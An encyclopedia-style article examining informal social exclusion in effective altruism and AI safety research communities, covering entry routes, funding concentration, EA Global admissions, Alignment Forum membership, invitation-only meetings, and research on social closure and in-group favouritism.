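# Informal social exclusion in effective altruism and existential-risk research communities

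## The communities concerned and how people enter them

Informal social exclusion is a loss of access or standing that results from social patterns rather than a stated rule. Some people who have tried to join effective altruism, or the research communities concerned with human extinction and advanced AI, describe being excluded in this way. They say nobody turned them away, but they lacked an insider's vocabulary, acquaintances or habits. Their reports concern several groups whose names writers often use interchangeably, so this section first distinguishes the groups and then describes how newcomers usually enter them.

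### The groups and where they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most for the resources spent. Philosophy graduate students in England started it, and its early members gave mainly to causes such as malaria nets and deworming. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI-focused publication Transformer, the movement now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants and counts existential risk from AI among its top concerns.

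Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. A person can hold this view without being involved in effective altruism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers of such risks study engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

AI safety is harder to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems belongs to the field. They find it appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations think and talk. Someone who studies bias in hiring software is reducing harm from AI, yet usually isn't part of the community that calls itself AI safety. That community consists of the researchers, funders and organisers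 working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and describes EA as heavily influencing its later development.

Yudkowsky also belongs to the rationalists, a network that grew up around blogs about clear reasoning and is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many central figures belong to two or three of these groups. They meet at the same conferences and shared offices, and a fairly small set of foundations pays for much of what they do.

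The overlap has limits, and the money shows one of them. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the best-known funder of AI safety. It is also a very large funder of global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that it and its partner foundation would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Nothing in that work requires a view about AI. In the other direction, plenty of people publish on AI safety without any visible tie to the EA network. Of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 had one of the field's dedicated organisations or funders behind them, against five of nine in 2019. (A language model sorted those papers by title and abstract, so the edges of the count are soft.)

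Critics and defenders disagree about how much these distinctions matter. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has been a neighbour of the rationalists for nearly twenty years, deliberately groups all of these communities together as "the EA formation". Olvera (2026), an insider, objects to this kind of merging in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. She writes that most of EA looks nothing like the headlines about AI doom, and that many members, even some who work in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. One counterargument comes from Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student whose work Shazeda Ahmed summarised in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Gleiberman distinguishes a "public EA" of palatable causes from a "core EA" of more contestable ideas, and argues that the first helps to bring in the second. Commitments of $4.5 billion make it hard to regard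 global health as just a way to promote other ideas, but they do not show which ideas matter most to the movement's leaders.

A forum post by someone who failed to get a hearing from AI safety researchers in Berkeley is weak evidence about a malaria charity in London, even if the post has "EA" in its title.

### The usual route in

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and four colleagues, 2024) begins with an imagined computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums where people debate the future of AI. The student then decides on a career, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Real histories are less orderly. Olvera, for example, read a book about effective altruism while on a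 diplomatic posting in West Africa and flew to California some months later for the movement's 2017 conference.

People usually first encounter these communities through a book, a friend, a student group or a website. The two most important websites are the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the movement's main place for discussion and is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also funds much of the local organising. LessWrong is the rationalists' forum. Transformer calls it a de facto gathering place for researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. LessWrong has a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, whose members must first earn "significant trust" from existing members. A job in alignment is not enough by itself. People usually earn that trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, so spending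 time there is almost a condition of full standing on the Alignment Forum.

Newcomers who want to change career tend to encounter 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and keeps a large job board sorted by cause. Its advisers rank problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness. On Overthink, Ahmed recalled that the AI listings had widened from a few specialist employers to Microsoft and the UK government. This kind of advice also shapes who pictures themselves in the field. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that 80,000 Hours features researchers far more often than people who build organisations, and that the surrounding culture prizes the lone technical contributor.

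Newcomers can then train through introductory reading courses, which student groups run and often call fellowships. Programmes for aspiring researchers include ARENA and the best-known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with established mentors. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that admission was nearly as competitive as at Harvard. A place on such a programme therefore works as a credential, and it gives the newcomer a mentor who can vouch for them later.

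Conferences serve a similar purpose over a weekend. The Centre for Effective Altruism organises the main series, EA Global, where people working on quite different causes share a venue and a student can talk to a grantmaker.

The last step is a grant or a job. Small individual grants have commonly led to jobs. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, paid out 327 grants totaling $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications, with immediate rejections included in the total. That rate is more than three years old and comes from one fund when funding was generous, so it is a poor guide to an applicant's chances now. For larger projects, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a 2026 call for founders who want to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, while some other funders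 don't take open applications.

Jobs are available at AI companies, at universities, in government and at non-profits such as METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. METR's staff show how the steps connect. Transformer found that several of its researchers came from leading AI companies and that it had hired people who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with EA ties.

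Insiders use the term "field-building" for deliberate efforts to create this route. *Building the field of AI safety*, on the EA Forum, defines it as any intervention meant to grow, shape or otherwise improve AI safety as an intellectual community.

### Size, money and place

The AI safety field is still small enough that people in one specialism can plausibly all know each other, directly or through a mutual acquaintance. An estimated 400 full-time-equivalent people worked in the field in 2022. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The total for late 2026 is probably higher, given the demand for training places.

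Funding is more concentrated than employment. Transformer put Coefficient Giving's spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million from January 2024 until the article appeared, shortly after the funder changed its name from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. MATS and ARENA depend on what Transformer describes as a tight circle of donors aligned with EA. Among AI safety papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, ten acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund and eight acknowledge the Future of Life Institute. Single grants can sustain a whole organisation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving.

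Much of this money is tied to the fortunes of the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the field's main individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have large holdings exposed to AI, and asks what a crash would do to the field. A boom would matter just as much. Anthropic, which many people with EA connections helped to build, went public in autumn 2026. It had already pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is unclear how much of that will go to AI safety. If a good part does, the field will have more donors, but many of the new ones will have worked at the same company.

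Location also limits who can enter the field. According to Transformer, most of the field is in London and the Bay Area, where funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings and colleagues are also housemates, friends and partners. The article gives no headcount by city and bases its account of social life on interviews and observation. It also notes that academics marry each other too, and that a field that worked almost alone for a decade was bound to become close. Still, a newcomer in Nairobi or Warsaw can read every forum post the day it appears and never hear about the vacancies people mention over dinner in London or the Bay Area.

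### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The fullest academic description of these arrangements is a paper by Ahmed and her colleagues in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. In an interview with Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed explained how the paper began. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events that was never quite in the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the group large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

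The researchers started with the fund's grants and asked who did AI safety work. Some recipients were computer science professors who had used the money to buy out a term's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Others had come to the work through the community. On Overthink, Ahmed said recruits typically had training in computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and sometimes in physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future.

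The authors argue from this material that groups interested in EA, longtermism, existential risk and artificial general intelligence have merged into a single "epistemic community". The term comes from the social study of knowledge and means a group with definite shared values and methods for producing knowledge. The claim implies that these groups not only overlap but also share ways of deciding what counts as a good question, a good answer and a credible person.

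The paper follows those practices through four sites:

- Web forums and career advice, where people find the community and learn to see their working lives in its terms.
- Forecasting, in which participants put probabilities and dates on developments in AI.
- AI safety research papers, many of which circulate on forums without formal peer review.
- Prize competitions, which offer money for work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

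Each of the four both produces ideas and draws people in, which the authors say keeps the community going. Members carry the shared outlook into companies, universities and policy organisations.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a research code, treats the paper as an ethnography and takes from it a picture of close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation. The analysis of the four sites draws largely on material the community itself has made public, so anyone can check it. Ahmed has also spoken of interviews, but at least some of them probably belong to a second project, on the daily work of alignment researchers, which is listed separately in a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Selection is also a problem, because a study that starts from one donor's grants and the community's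 own forums will find people with dense ties to each other and will tend to miss safety researchers who never use the forums.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed one another's papers. They also said that several papers had struggled elsewhere because reviewers found them too negative or too sweeping. Metcalf thinks those reviewers were wrong and that the papers rest on solid historical and sociological evidence. He may be right, but the special issue's reviewers were fellow critics of the AI industry, and no sceptical insider seems to have been among them.

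*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields". Its map of collaborations shows researchers with mixed credentials connecting the academic and corporate worlds. This description and the earlier one of a single merged community can both be true if the community has a close-knit core and a growing number of people at its edges who also belong elsewhere.

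### Complaints of insularity, 2015 to 2026

Outsiders have criticized EA for about as long as EA has been interested in AI. In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan published "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", which Ahmed still cites. Srinivasan criticized the movement's politics rather than who could enter it. In Ahmed's summary, EA let people feel part of a radical change while they kept the status quo in place.

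At that time, academics and safety researchers outside universities kept their distance from each other. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". In 2023, Krueger complained on LessWrong that safety researchers outside universities were not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. He listed the reasons they gave him, the first of which was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

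The 2024 special issue brought the charge of insularity into academic publishing, and Transformer's article, which quotes many people inside the field, showed that insiders were making it too. In 2026, as AI safety became a national political issue, the complaints multiplied and spread to new targets. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) wrote a guide to the factions for NPR's audience because the familiar story of two opposing camps no longer fitted. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticized a technical community for raising the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, calls the community "dynamic, yet insular", with its own terminology and sources of knowledge, and notes that it developed mainly outside universities.

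Ahmed's own emphasis has shifted over the same period. In an interview for UCLA DataX, *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she was more concerned with how widely the community's ideas have spread than with how closed it is. She estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential figures in AI came from AI safety. By November, Williams (2026) was complaining in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had let one group of outsiders, the AI companies, get much too close.

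## Formal barriers and informal exclusion

Conference reviewers, mentors, grantmakers and employers can all reject a newcomer who follows the usual route. People can also exclude a newcomer informally, for example by not inviting them to dinner. These are different problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse, but writers often call both "gatekeeping".

### Definitions and tests

A formal barrier is a stated requirement or selection step that an identifiable person or organisation applies and that someone can fail. Examples are a required degree, a conference application and a ticket price. Informal exclusion works through social patterns. Someone who never hears of a vacancy because they know nobody at the organisation is informally excluded, even though no one has rejected them.

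Four tests separate the two in most cases:

- Is there a stated criterion?
- Is there an identifiable decider?
- Does the person receive notice of the outcome?
- Can the person contest the outcome or try again?

Passing all four tests indicates a formal barrier, and failing all four indicates informal exclusion. The tests do not show whether a barrier is fair. A club would pass all four if it published a rule against admitting women, named its committee, wrote to everyone it rejected and heard appeals.

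Informal exclusion is harder to see than a formal rejection because no single event marks it. People outside a circle of friends get no rejection email and can at most come to suspect that they are being excluded. Informal exclusion is also harder to measure, since there is no list of people who tried to get in. According to *EA Global admissions bar*, a post by the team that runs the EA Global conferences, 3,460 people applied in 2024 and the team approved 84.45% of them. Nobody could produce a comparable figure for the people who would have benefited from a conversation in a shared house in Berkeley. Informal exclusion is also nearly impossible to appeal, because there is no decision to reverse and often no one thinks they made one.

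The lack of a record also makes complaints hard to assess. Someone may get no response because their work is weak or only because they lack friends in the field, and in either case they may sincerely blame a clique.

Outsiders can be excluded without anyone intending it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because a stranger from the internet needs vetting. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but if enough small teams do it, strangers will get fewer chances than equally able people whom the teams already know.

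### Social closure and structureless groups

The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), called a social relationship closed when its members bar outsiders from taking part or admit them only on certain conditions. He thought that groups tend to close when members compete for something scarce and expect to do better with fewer rivals. In his account, members then justify excluding outsiders by pointing to a characteristic such as language, religion or origin, and almost any visible one will do.

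Frank Parkin developed the idea of social closure in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), distinguishing exclusion, in which a group protects its advantages from people below it, from usurpation, in which the people below try to win a share. He counted educational credentials, which are formal barriers, among the main tools of exclusion in modern capitalist societies. The theory therefore gives no reason to treat written requirements as a harmless alternative to cliques.

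Closure theory partly fits EA and AI safety. Grants and training places are scarce, and the people who hold them gain from having fewer rivals. But these communities also spend a lot of money on recruiting, which groups trying to limit competition would be unlikely to do.

Jo Freeman's account of exclusion doesn't require such a motive. Freeman (1972) wrote *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* about American women's liberation groups that prided themselves on having no leaders or formal organisation. She argued that any group that meets for long enough will acquire a structure, whatever its members intend. If they don't set up an explicit one, the structure will consist of friendships. Friends talk between meetings, consult each other before decisions and listen to each other more closely, so they have more power than the other members. Freeman emphasised that the elites these friendship groups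 form are not conspiracies.

As a result, only a few people know how the group really makes its decisions, and the others remain confused or begin to suspect that something is happening without their knowledge. The group also can't take away the friends' power, because it never granted that power.

People get into the circle through the same qualities that others look for in a friend. Freeman lists class background, age, marital status, personality and free time among them, and contrasts these with competence and dedication to the cause. A newcomer's best tactic was to befriend a well-respected insider, but a woman with a full-time job rarely had time to do so.

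Freeman recommended that groups adopt explicit procedures. They should delegate particular tasks to particular people, hold them answerable to those who chose them, spread and rotate authority, allocate work by ability, and share information and resources widely. She thought informal structure was inevitable and sometimes useful, but that these procedures would give members outside it some means of challenging it.

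Freeman's essay is based on experience and gives no figures. EA also differs from the groups she described because it has many organisations with boards, job titles and application forms. Her argument still applies, since Freeman held that a formally structured group may also have an informal structure, and nobody elects the leaders of EA as a whole. But it implies a weaker effect in EA than in a group with no procedures.

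In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), Cathy Levine replied to Freeman that formal structure does not cure elitism. Levine thought meetings reward people who are aggressive, charismatic and articulate, whereas members of a small group who trust one another can notice these differences in style and learn to work with them. Levine wanted a movement modelled on friendship, which Freeman distrusted as a basis for power. This seems unworkable for a field of more than a thousand people dividing up large sums of money, because they can't all be friends. Levine's complaint about formal settings is harder to dismiss, because application forms also reward a certain style, and people who are good at filling them in are not always good at the work.

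### The tests on real cases

| Case | Stated criterion | Identifiable decider | Notice | Contest or retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retry |
| EA Global | Yes, but partly subjective | Yes | Yes | Retry, usually without feedback |
| Job asking for familiarity with EA | Yes, but open to interpretation | Yes | Usually | At the next vacancy |
| Alignment Forum, posts by non-members | Broad | Yes | Within three days | Revise or ask |
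| Alignment Forum, membership | Broad | Partly | No | No clear route |
| Invitation-only leaders' meetings | Broad | Yes | No | No |

MATS is the easiest case to classify. Anyone can apply, the programme and its mentors select participants, and rejected applicants can try again in a later round. Its low admission rate makes it a severe formal barrier but is not evidence of informal exclusion. Social patterns may still affect who thinks of applying and whose referees a mentor recognises.

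EA Global's admissions process looks almost as clear. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judges applicants on two main criteria. One is "EA context", meaning understanding of and engagement with the movement's core ideas. The other is whether the applicant is in a position to make progress on a career path that fits those ideas, or to help others do so. One member of the admissions team reads each application, and one or two more read the borderline ones. Rejected applicants can apply to the next conference without penalty.

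In 2022 members of the movement argued in public about whether CEA should let everyone into its conference. Supporters of open admission said that nobody can reliably spot promising people in advance, and that a filter based on current ideas of promise would screen out people with new ones. They added that conscientious members were staying away to avoid taking a place from someone better. The organisers answered that the number of places was not fixed and that they admitted everyone above the bar. They also corrected their acceptance emails, which had been asking people who could not attend to give up their spot for another applicant. They defended the bar by saying that the event exists mainly for one-to-one meetings, and that the experienced people whom everyone hopes to meet would be less eager to come to an open event. Among the attendees they surveyed in San Francisco that year, all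 of whom had been admitted, 53% wanted the conference to stay the same size and 34% wanted it larger.

CEA kept its admissions bar but changed how it applied and explained it. From 2024 the team gave less weight to EA context when an applicant had substantial work experience, and it later published its criteria and approval rates. The approval rate rose from about 76% in 2022 to 84% in 2024, but applications fell from 5,988 to 3,460, so approvals dropped from roughly 4,550 to 2,920. The organisers suspect that many qualified people don't apply because they wrongly believe the bar is very high, though they also mention reduced travel support and limited marketing. If they are right about that belief, some people are staying away because of the conference's reputation, even though its reviewers would have admitted them.

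The average also hides a difference between newcomers and other applicants. CEA Groups Team (2024), in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, reported that about three quarters of undergraduate applicants were accepted in 2024, but only about half of first-time undergraduate applicants to the 2025 Bay Area conference. EA Global still required an application in 2026 and referred applicants to the same published bar. Solar (2026), in *David Solar's Quick takes*, called that bar more accessible than people often assume and expected the London conference in May to be the largest yet.

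### Formal procedures with informal criteria

The admissions process at EA Global is formal, but reviewers look partly for familiarity with the community. In the published examples, an applicant who works on an unusual cause can do well by acknowledging that the movement doesn't usually rank it highly and explaining why that is a mistake, while one who writes that the same cause is obviously in line with EA principles may appear to have misunderstood them. The organisers welcome dissent, but applicants have to know the movement's position to dissent in the right way.

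When assessing applications, CEA staff consider how well they think the applicant understands EA and what the person would add to the social environment, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree about the result. They rarely give specific feedback, because they receive thousands of applications and often have nothing constructive to say. They will read extra information from applicants who think the staff missed something. This is a mixed type, in which a formal procedure applies an informal criterion. Applicants get a decision and can try again, but they have no reliable way to learn what to change.

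*My personal story of rejection from EA Global* shows the effect on one applicant, a physician who had chosen medicine on the movement's advice to earn money and give it away. CEA rejected the physician three times between winter 2021 and September 2022, and took four months to answer the second application. In the third, the physician mentioned two prominent acquaintances, one of them Sam Bankman-Fried, and a well-connected friend recommended the application directly to the admissions team. CEA rejected it the next day and declined to explain why. The physician then listed possible reasons, starting with the fear that EA was downgrading animal welfare.

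The story is weak evidence for the theory that friends get friends in, because here the connections failed. It fits Freeman's observation about confusion and suspicion much better. CEA's reasons are not known, so it is impossible to tell whether it judged well. After others had read a draft of the post, the physician conceded that the application contained possible red flags.

When a job advertisement asks for familiarity with effective altruism, its wording alone doesn't show whether the barrier is formal or informal. The employer has stated a criterion, and a candidate can read the standard books in a few weeks. If the interviewers test knowledge that the job requires, this is an ordinary formal barrier, like asking an accountant to know tax law. But if they look for the right acquaintances, or for general agreement with the movement's outlook (insiders call this value alignment), candidates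 can't tell from the advertisement what they have to show.

### Membership that rests on trust

The AI Alignment Forum, the selective offshoot of LessWrong, has separate procedures for reviewing posts and admitting members. When a non-member submits a post, the forum promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation of any rejection. Few academic journals respond that quickly. During the review, the post appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it.

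According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 forum members could post without review and promote other people's work to the site. The administrators were likely to offer someone membership only after several existing members had become excited about that person's work.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a post by a doctoral student in machine learning, describes how the student applied twice through the website in 2020 and heard nothing. The student got a response only after a co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator.

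An administrator replied in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team does not answer applications, but looks at them when it next decides whom to invite. The administrator said that the bar is so high because members act as curators, and that almost every researcher consulted before the launch had refused to take part in an open forum because the quality of discussion on such sites is so low. The administrator added that the student could have used the site's chat button, which usually gets a reply within 24 hours, but the student had never realised that it was a chat button.

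The student didn't object to a high bar, but wanted acceptance rates or examples of a sufficient record, and warned that membership based so heavily on trust could look like an old boys' club. The administrator argued that most academic discussion happens in closed venues, while everyone can at least read the forum. The student disagreed, saying academia is open in the sense that matters because anyone can submit a paper to a conference and take part if the reviewers accept it.

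Both points are fair, and the tests help locate the problem. A candidate for membership gets no notice and has no clear way to retry, and the criterion is too vague for most people to know whether they meet it. The loss is modest, though. A non-member can still publish and reply to comments, but has no power to decide what others see.

### Meetings by invitation

The leaders' meetings have no application process, so no one can be formally rejected. *Leaders Forum*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, dates the first meeting to 2016. The organisers renamed the event the Coordination Forum in 2020 to play down the idea of leadership, and it became the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. "Meta" here refers to building the community rather than working on a particular cause.

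According to CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), the organisers arrived at 43 attendees by consulting two named people and taking suggestions from the first invitees. They wanted a group that roughly represented the community-building work under way. One reader pointed out that only one attendee worked primarily on animals. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* says the organisers chose about 40 people for their ability to contribute to strategies on the movement's brand and funding.

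It is known who chooses the attendees, and the criterion is broad, but an outsider receives no notice and has nothing to contest. By these tests, exclusion from the meetings is informal, even though the organisers select attendees deliberately. This doesn't make the meetings improper, since a working meeting of forty people has to leave out nearly everyone, and not being invited is a real loss only if something important depends on attending. CEA said that attendees make their own decisions and that the forum is not a collective decision-making body, but acknowledged that the discussions might influence those decisions and further entrench the attendees' roles.

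Each year, 31 attendees agreed to let CEA publish their names, and 14 names appear on both lists. More than half of those named in 2024 were therefore new to the public list, which is evidence against a completely static inner circle. This is only a rough check, because about ten attendees a year kept their names private and some of them may have come both times.

One critic of that privacy wrote that people should help to shape EA only if they accept scrutiny. A defender replied that barring private attendees from such conferences would achieve little, because much of their influence operates elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence of private attendance, but it also concedes Freeman's main point.

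People at the edges of these communities may gain the most from an invitation. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* announced a larger closed meeting, for about 160 people working on existential risk, and said that past evaluations of similar events had often found that attendees with fewer prior connections benefited most. But an organiser has to notice these people before inviting them. Insiders do not seem hostile to them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 forum. Of the statements about AI safety, respondents agreed most strongly that the work should include many more people who are not into effective altruism.

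### When formal barriers exclude more people

Replacing informal judgement with written rules would make exclusion easier to see, but would not always reduce it. Money is the clearest example. Based on the 2024 approval rate, CEA rejected about 540 applications to EA Global. In the comments on *EA Global admissions bar*, an organiser reported that 216 people cancelled their tickets that year because they could not afford to attend. Another 360 people, from the Bay Area and London conferences alone, did not attend after CEA turned down their requests for travel support. These groups may overlap, and some of the 360 may have had other reasons for staying away. Even so, cost may have kept out about as many people as the reviewers did. An open conference with no travel fund would still favour people who live nearby or have savings.

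Some people also need a visa to attend an event, and the community doesn't decide who gets one. CEA can approve an applicant from Nairobi for a conference in London, but the British authorities can still refuse the visa.

Degree requirements work in a similar way. If the Alignment Forum required a doctorate instead of relying on its members' trust, it could pass all four tests, but it would shut out the self-taught researchers who can now earn a place by posting good work on LessWrong. A doctorate takes years, and the average computer science stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. An employer who replaces friends' recommendations with two weeks of unpaid trial work similarly excludes people who can't go two weeks without pay.

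Freeman thought formal procedure helped overworked people because it spared them the hours of socialising that informal influence requires. This holds as long as the procedure takes less time and money than the socialising.

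## Preference for insiders and the demand for value alignment

When EA and the fields around it choose people, whether through application forms or friends' recommendations, they often look for value alignment, meaning agreement with the community's aims and outlook. Defenders consider this sensible for a movement with a mission, while critics suspect that insiders are often just favouring their own.

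### Groupishness and its lookalikes

Groupishness is the tendency to favour, trust and imitate members of one's own group because they are members. Suppose a grantmaker prefers a proposal from an EA member to an equally good one from a stranger. The preference is groupish if the grantmaker would lose it on learning that the preferred applicant had no connection to EA, with everything else unchanged. But the grantmaker could make the same decision for several other reasons.

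Friendship is one possible explanation for the preference for insiders. People tend to befriend people like themselves (homophily), so a grantmaker who backs a housemate may simply be backing a friend. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes a scale of social behaviour that runs from treating each other purely as individuals, as old friends nearly do, to treating each other purely as members of groups, as soldiers from opposing armies nearly do in battle. An EA member in Manila whom nobody in Oxford has met gains nothing from friendship there, but could still benefit if people in Oxford favour fellow EA members.

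Members may also trust each other because they have examined the same arguments and reached the same conclusion. *EA Culture and Causes*, a forum post arguing that the movement should be less of a community, concedes that members can hardly tell this kind of convergence from groupthink while it is happening, because people usually recognise groupthink only after a fiasco. The post therefore looks at habits unrelated to the movement's purpose. It says that polyamory and a liking for "cuddle-piles" are much more common among EAs and rationalists than elsewhere, although neither follows from arguments about malaria or AI.

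That is suggestive, but self-selection could also explain it. People who enjoy unconventional ideas may be more likely both to try polyamory and to read about AI risk, long before they meet a member. The post's author accepts that some of the similarity comes from traits people already had, but complains that EA also unintentionally selects newcomers for arbitrary traits that existing members share, and that people grow more alike after joining.

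A survey of current members can show that they agree, but not why. Surveying the same people before they joined and again some years later would help separate these explanations.

### Tajfel's minimal groups

To test whether membership alone produces favouritism, psychologists have to create groups whose members share almost nothing else. The advantage, as Dunham (2018) explains in *Mere Membership*, is that a bias in such a group can't depend on anything people have had to learn about it.

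Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, ran experiments of this kind around 1970. One involved 64 schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, in groups of eight, who already knew each other from school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The researchers asked them to estimate numbers of dots, then told each boy privately that he was, for example, an overestimator or an underestimator. Another experiment divided 48 boys into a "Klee group" and a "Kandinsky group", supposedly by their taste in paintings, according to Age of the Sage's *social identity theory, henri tajfel, john turner*. In both experiments, the researchers actually assigned the boys at random.

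Each boy then divided money between other boys. He knew their groups but not their identities, and he couldn't pay himself. The options made him choose between different aims. In an invented example, he could give 17 points to a member of his own group and 21 to a member of the other, or give them 11 and 9. The first option gives both recipients more, but only the second puts his own group ahead.

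*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the boys in Tajfel's experiments consistently favoured their own group, even when this meant a smaller total payout. The work became famous for the conclusion, given in the summary of Tajfel's 1970 Scientific American article *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, that just dividing people into groups is apparently enough to make them discriminate.

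Later researchers have found the effect fairly reliably. In 2017, Pechar and Kranton reviewed more than four decades of studies. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues' summary of that review, favouritism grew when participants believed they had chosen their group or felt that its members shared a common fate, and when experimenters primed loyalty or competitiveness. It shrank when experimenters emphasised equality. Most participants were white, middle-class university students from rich countries.

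*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) studied 1,850 participants, who repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player gained a lot. The odds of the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group, and favouritism appeared in every country studied. The groups weren't quite minimal, because participants had first competed for a bonus against someone from the other group, a step the researchers included to make membership matter more.

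People can favour insiders without disliking outsiders. In *Is there prejudice from thin air?*, Dang, Ekim and colleagues (2020) tested 99 people and found strong favouritism towards the in-group but little sign of hostility to the out-group. Similarly, many excluded people in EA describe indifference more often than rudeness.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the effect. In Tajfel's design, people in the same group have also given the same answer or had the same luck, so group membership can't be separated from similarity. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, separated the two by leaving out the groups. Participants learned only whether another person's judgement or coin toss had matched their own, and they still favoured people who matched. In the simpler versions of the task, which had 75 participants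 per experiment, they gave 43.1% more money to people who matched, according to Ramsey's slides, *Group bias and discrimination*. Ramsey claims only that part of what psychologists have credited to groups may come from similarity between individuals, not that groups are unimportant.

Likewise, idw's *People like to share* (2026) reports that participants in a study of 25 nations were more generous to people from countries they saw as similar to their own.

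Another explanation is that people favour their group because they expect its members to return the favour. In *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016) note that recent research had cast doubt on whether this expectation can be separated from the effect of categories. In their two studies, people interacted over time, and favouritism rose or fell depending on the groups' initial relations. A single round of choices between strangers may therefore be a poor guide to a community that has existed for fifteen years.

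Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, objects to the way textbooks use Tajfel's experiments. The participants had no information about merit, need or past dealings, which people normally use to divide money. They chose from tables that highlighted the contrast between groups, and probably realised what sort of experiment they were in. Lönnqvist finds no evidence of wrongdoing by Tajfel, but thinks the clean result has encouraged an overly general claim about human bias.

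These findings apply only indirectly to a movement with a real purpose. An EA grantmaker has a reason to favour someone who shares the fund's goals, since that person is more likely to spend the money on them. The boys in Tajfel's Bristol experiments had no good reason to favour their own group, so their preference for insiders proved bias, while the same preference in EA does not. The experiments still give reason to expect that membership, or mere resemblance, will add some favouritism beyond what the shared goal justifies.

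How much it adds is uncertain. EA has the two features that strengthened favouritism in Pechar and Kranton's review: people choose to join it, and many of them believe they share responsibility for an urgent problem. EA also promotes impartiality, which ought to weaken favouritism. But generosity does not necessarily protect against it. In most of the countries Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup studied, the more generous participants discriminated more between the groups. Lönnqvist's criticism suggests that the effect will be largest where people know least about the candidates. An organiser writing a guest list from memory is closer to the position of Tajfel's boys than an employer with the results of a work test is.

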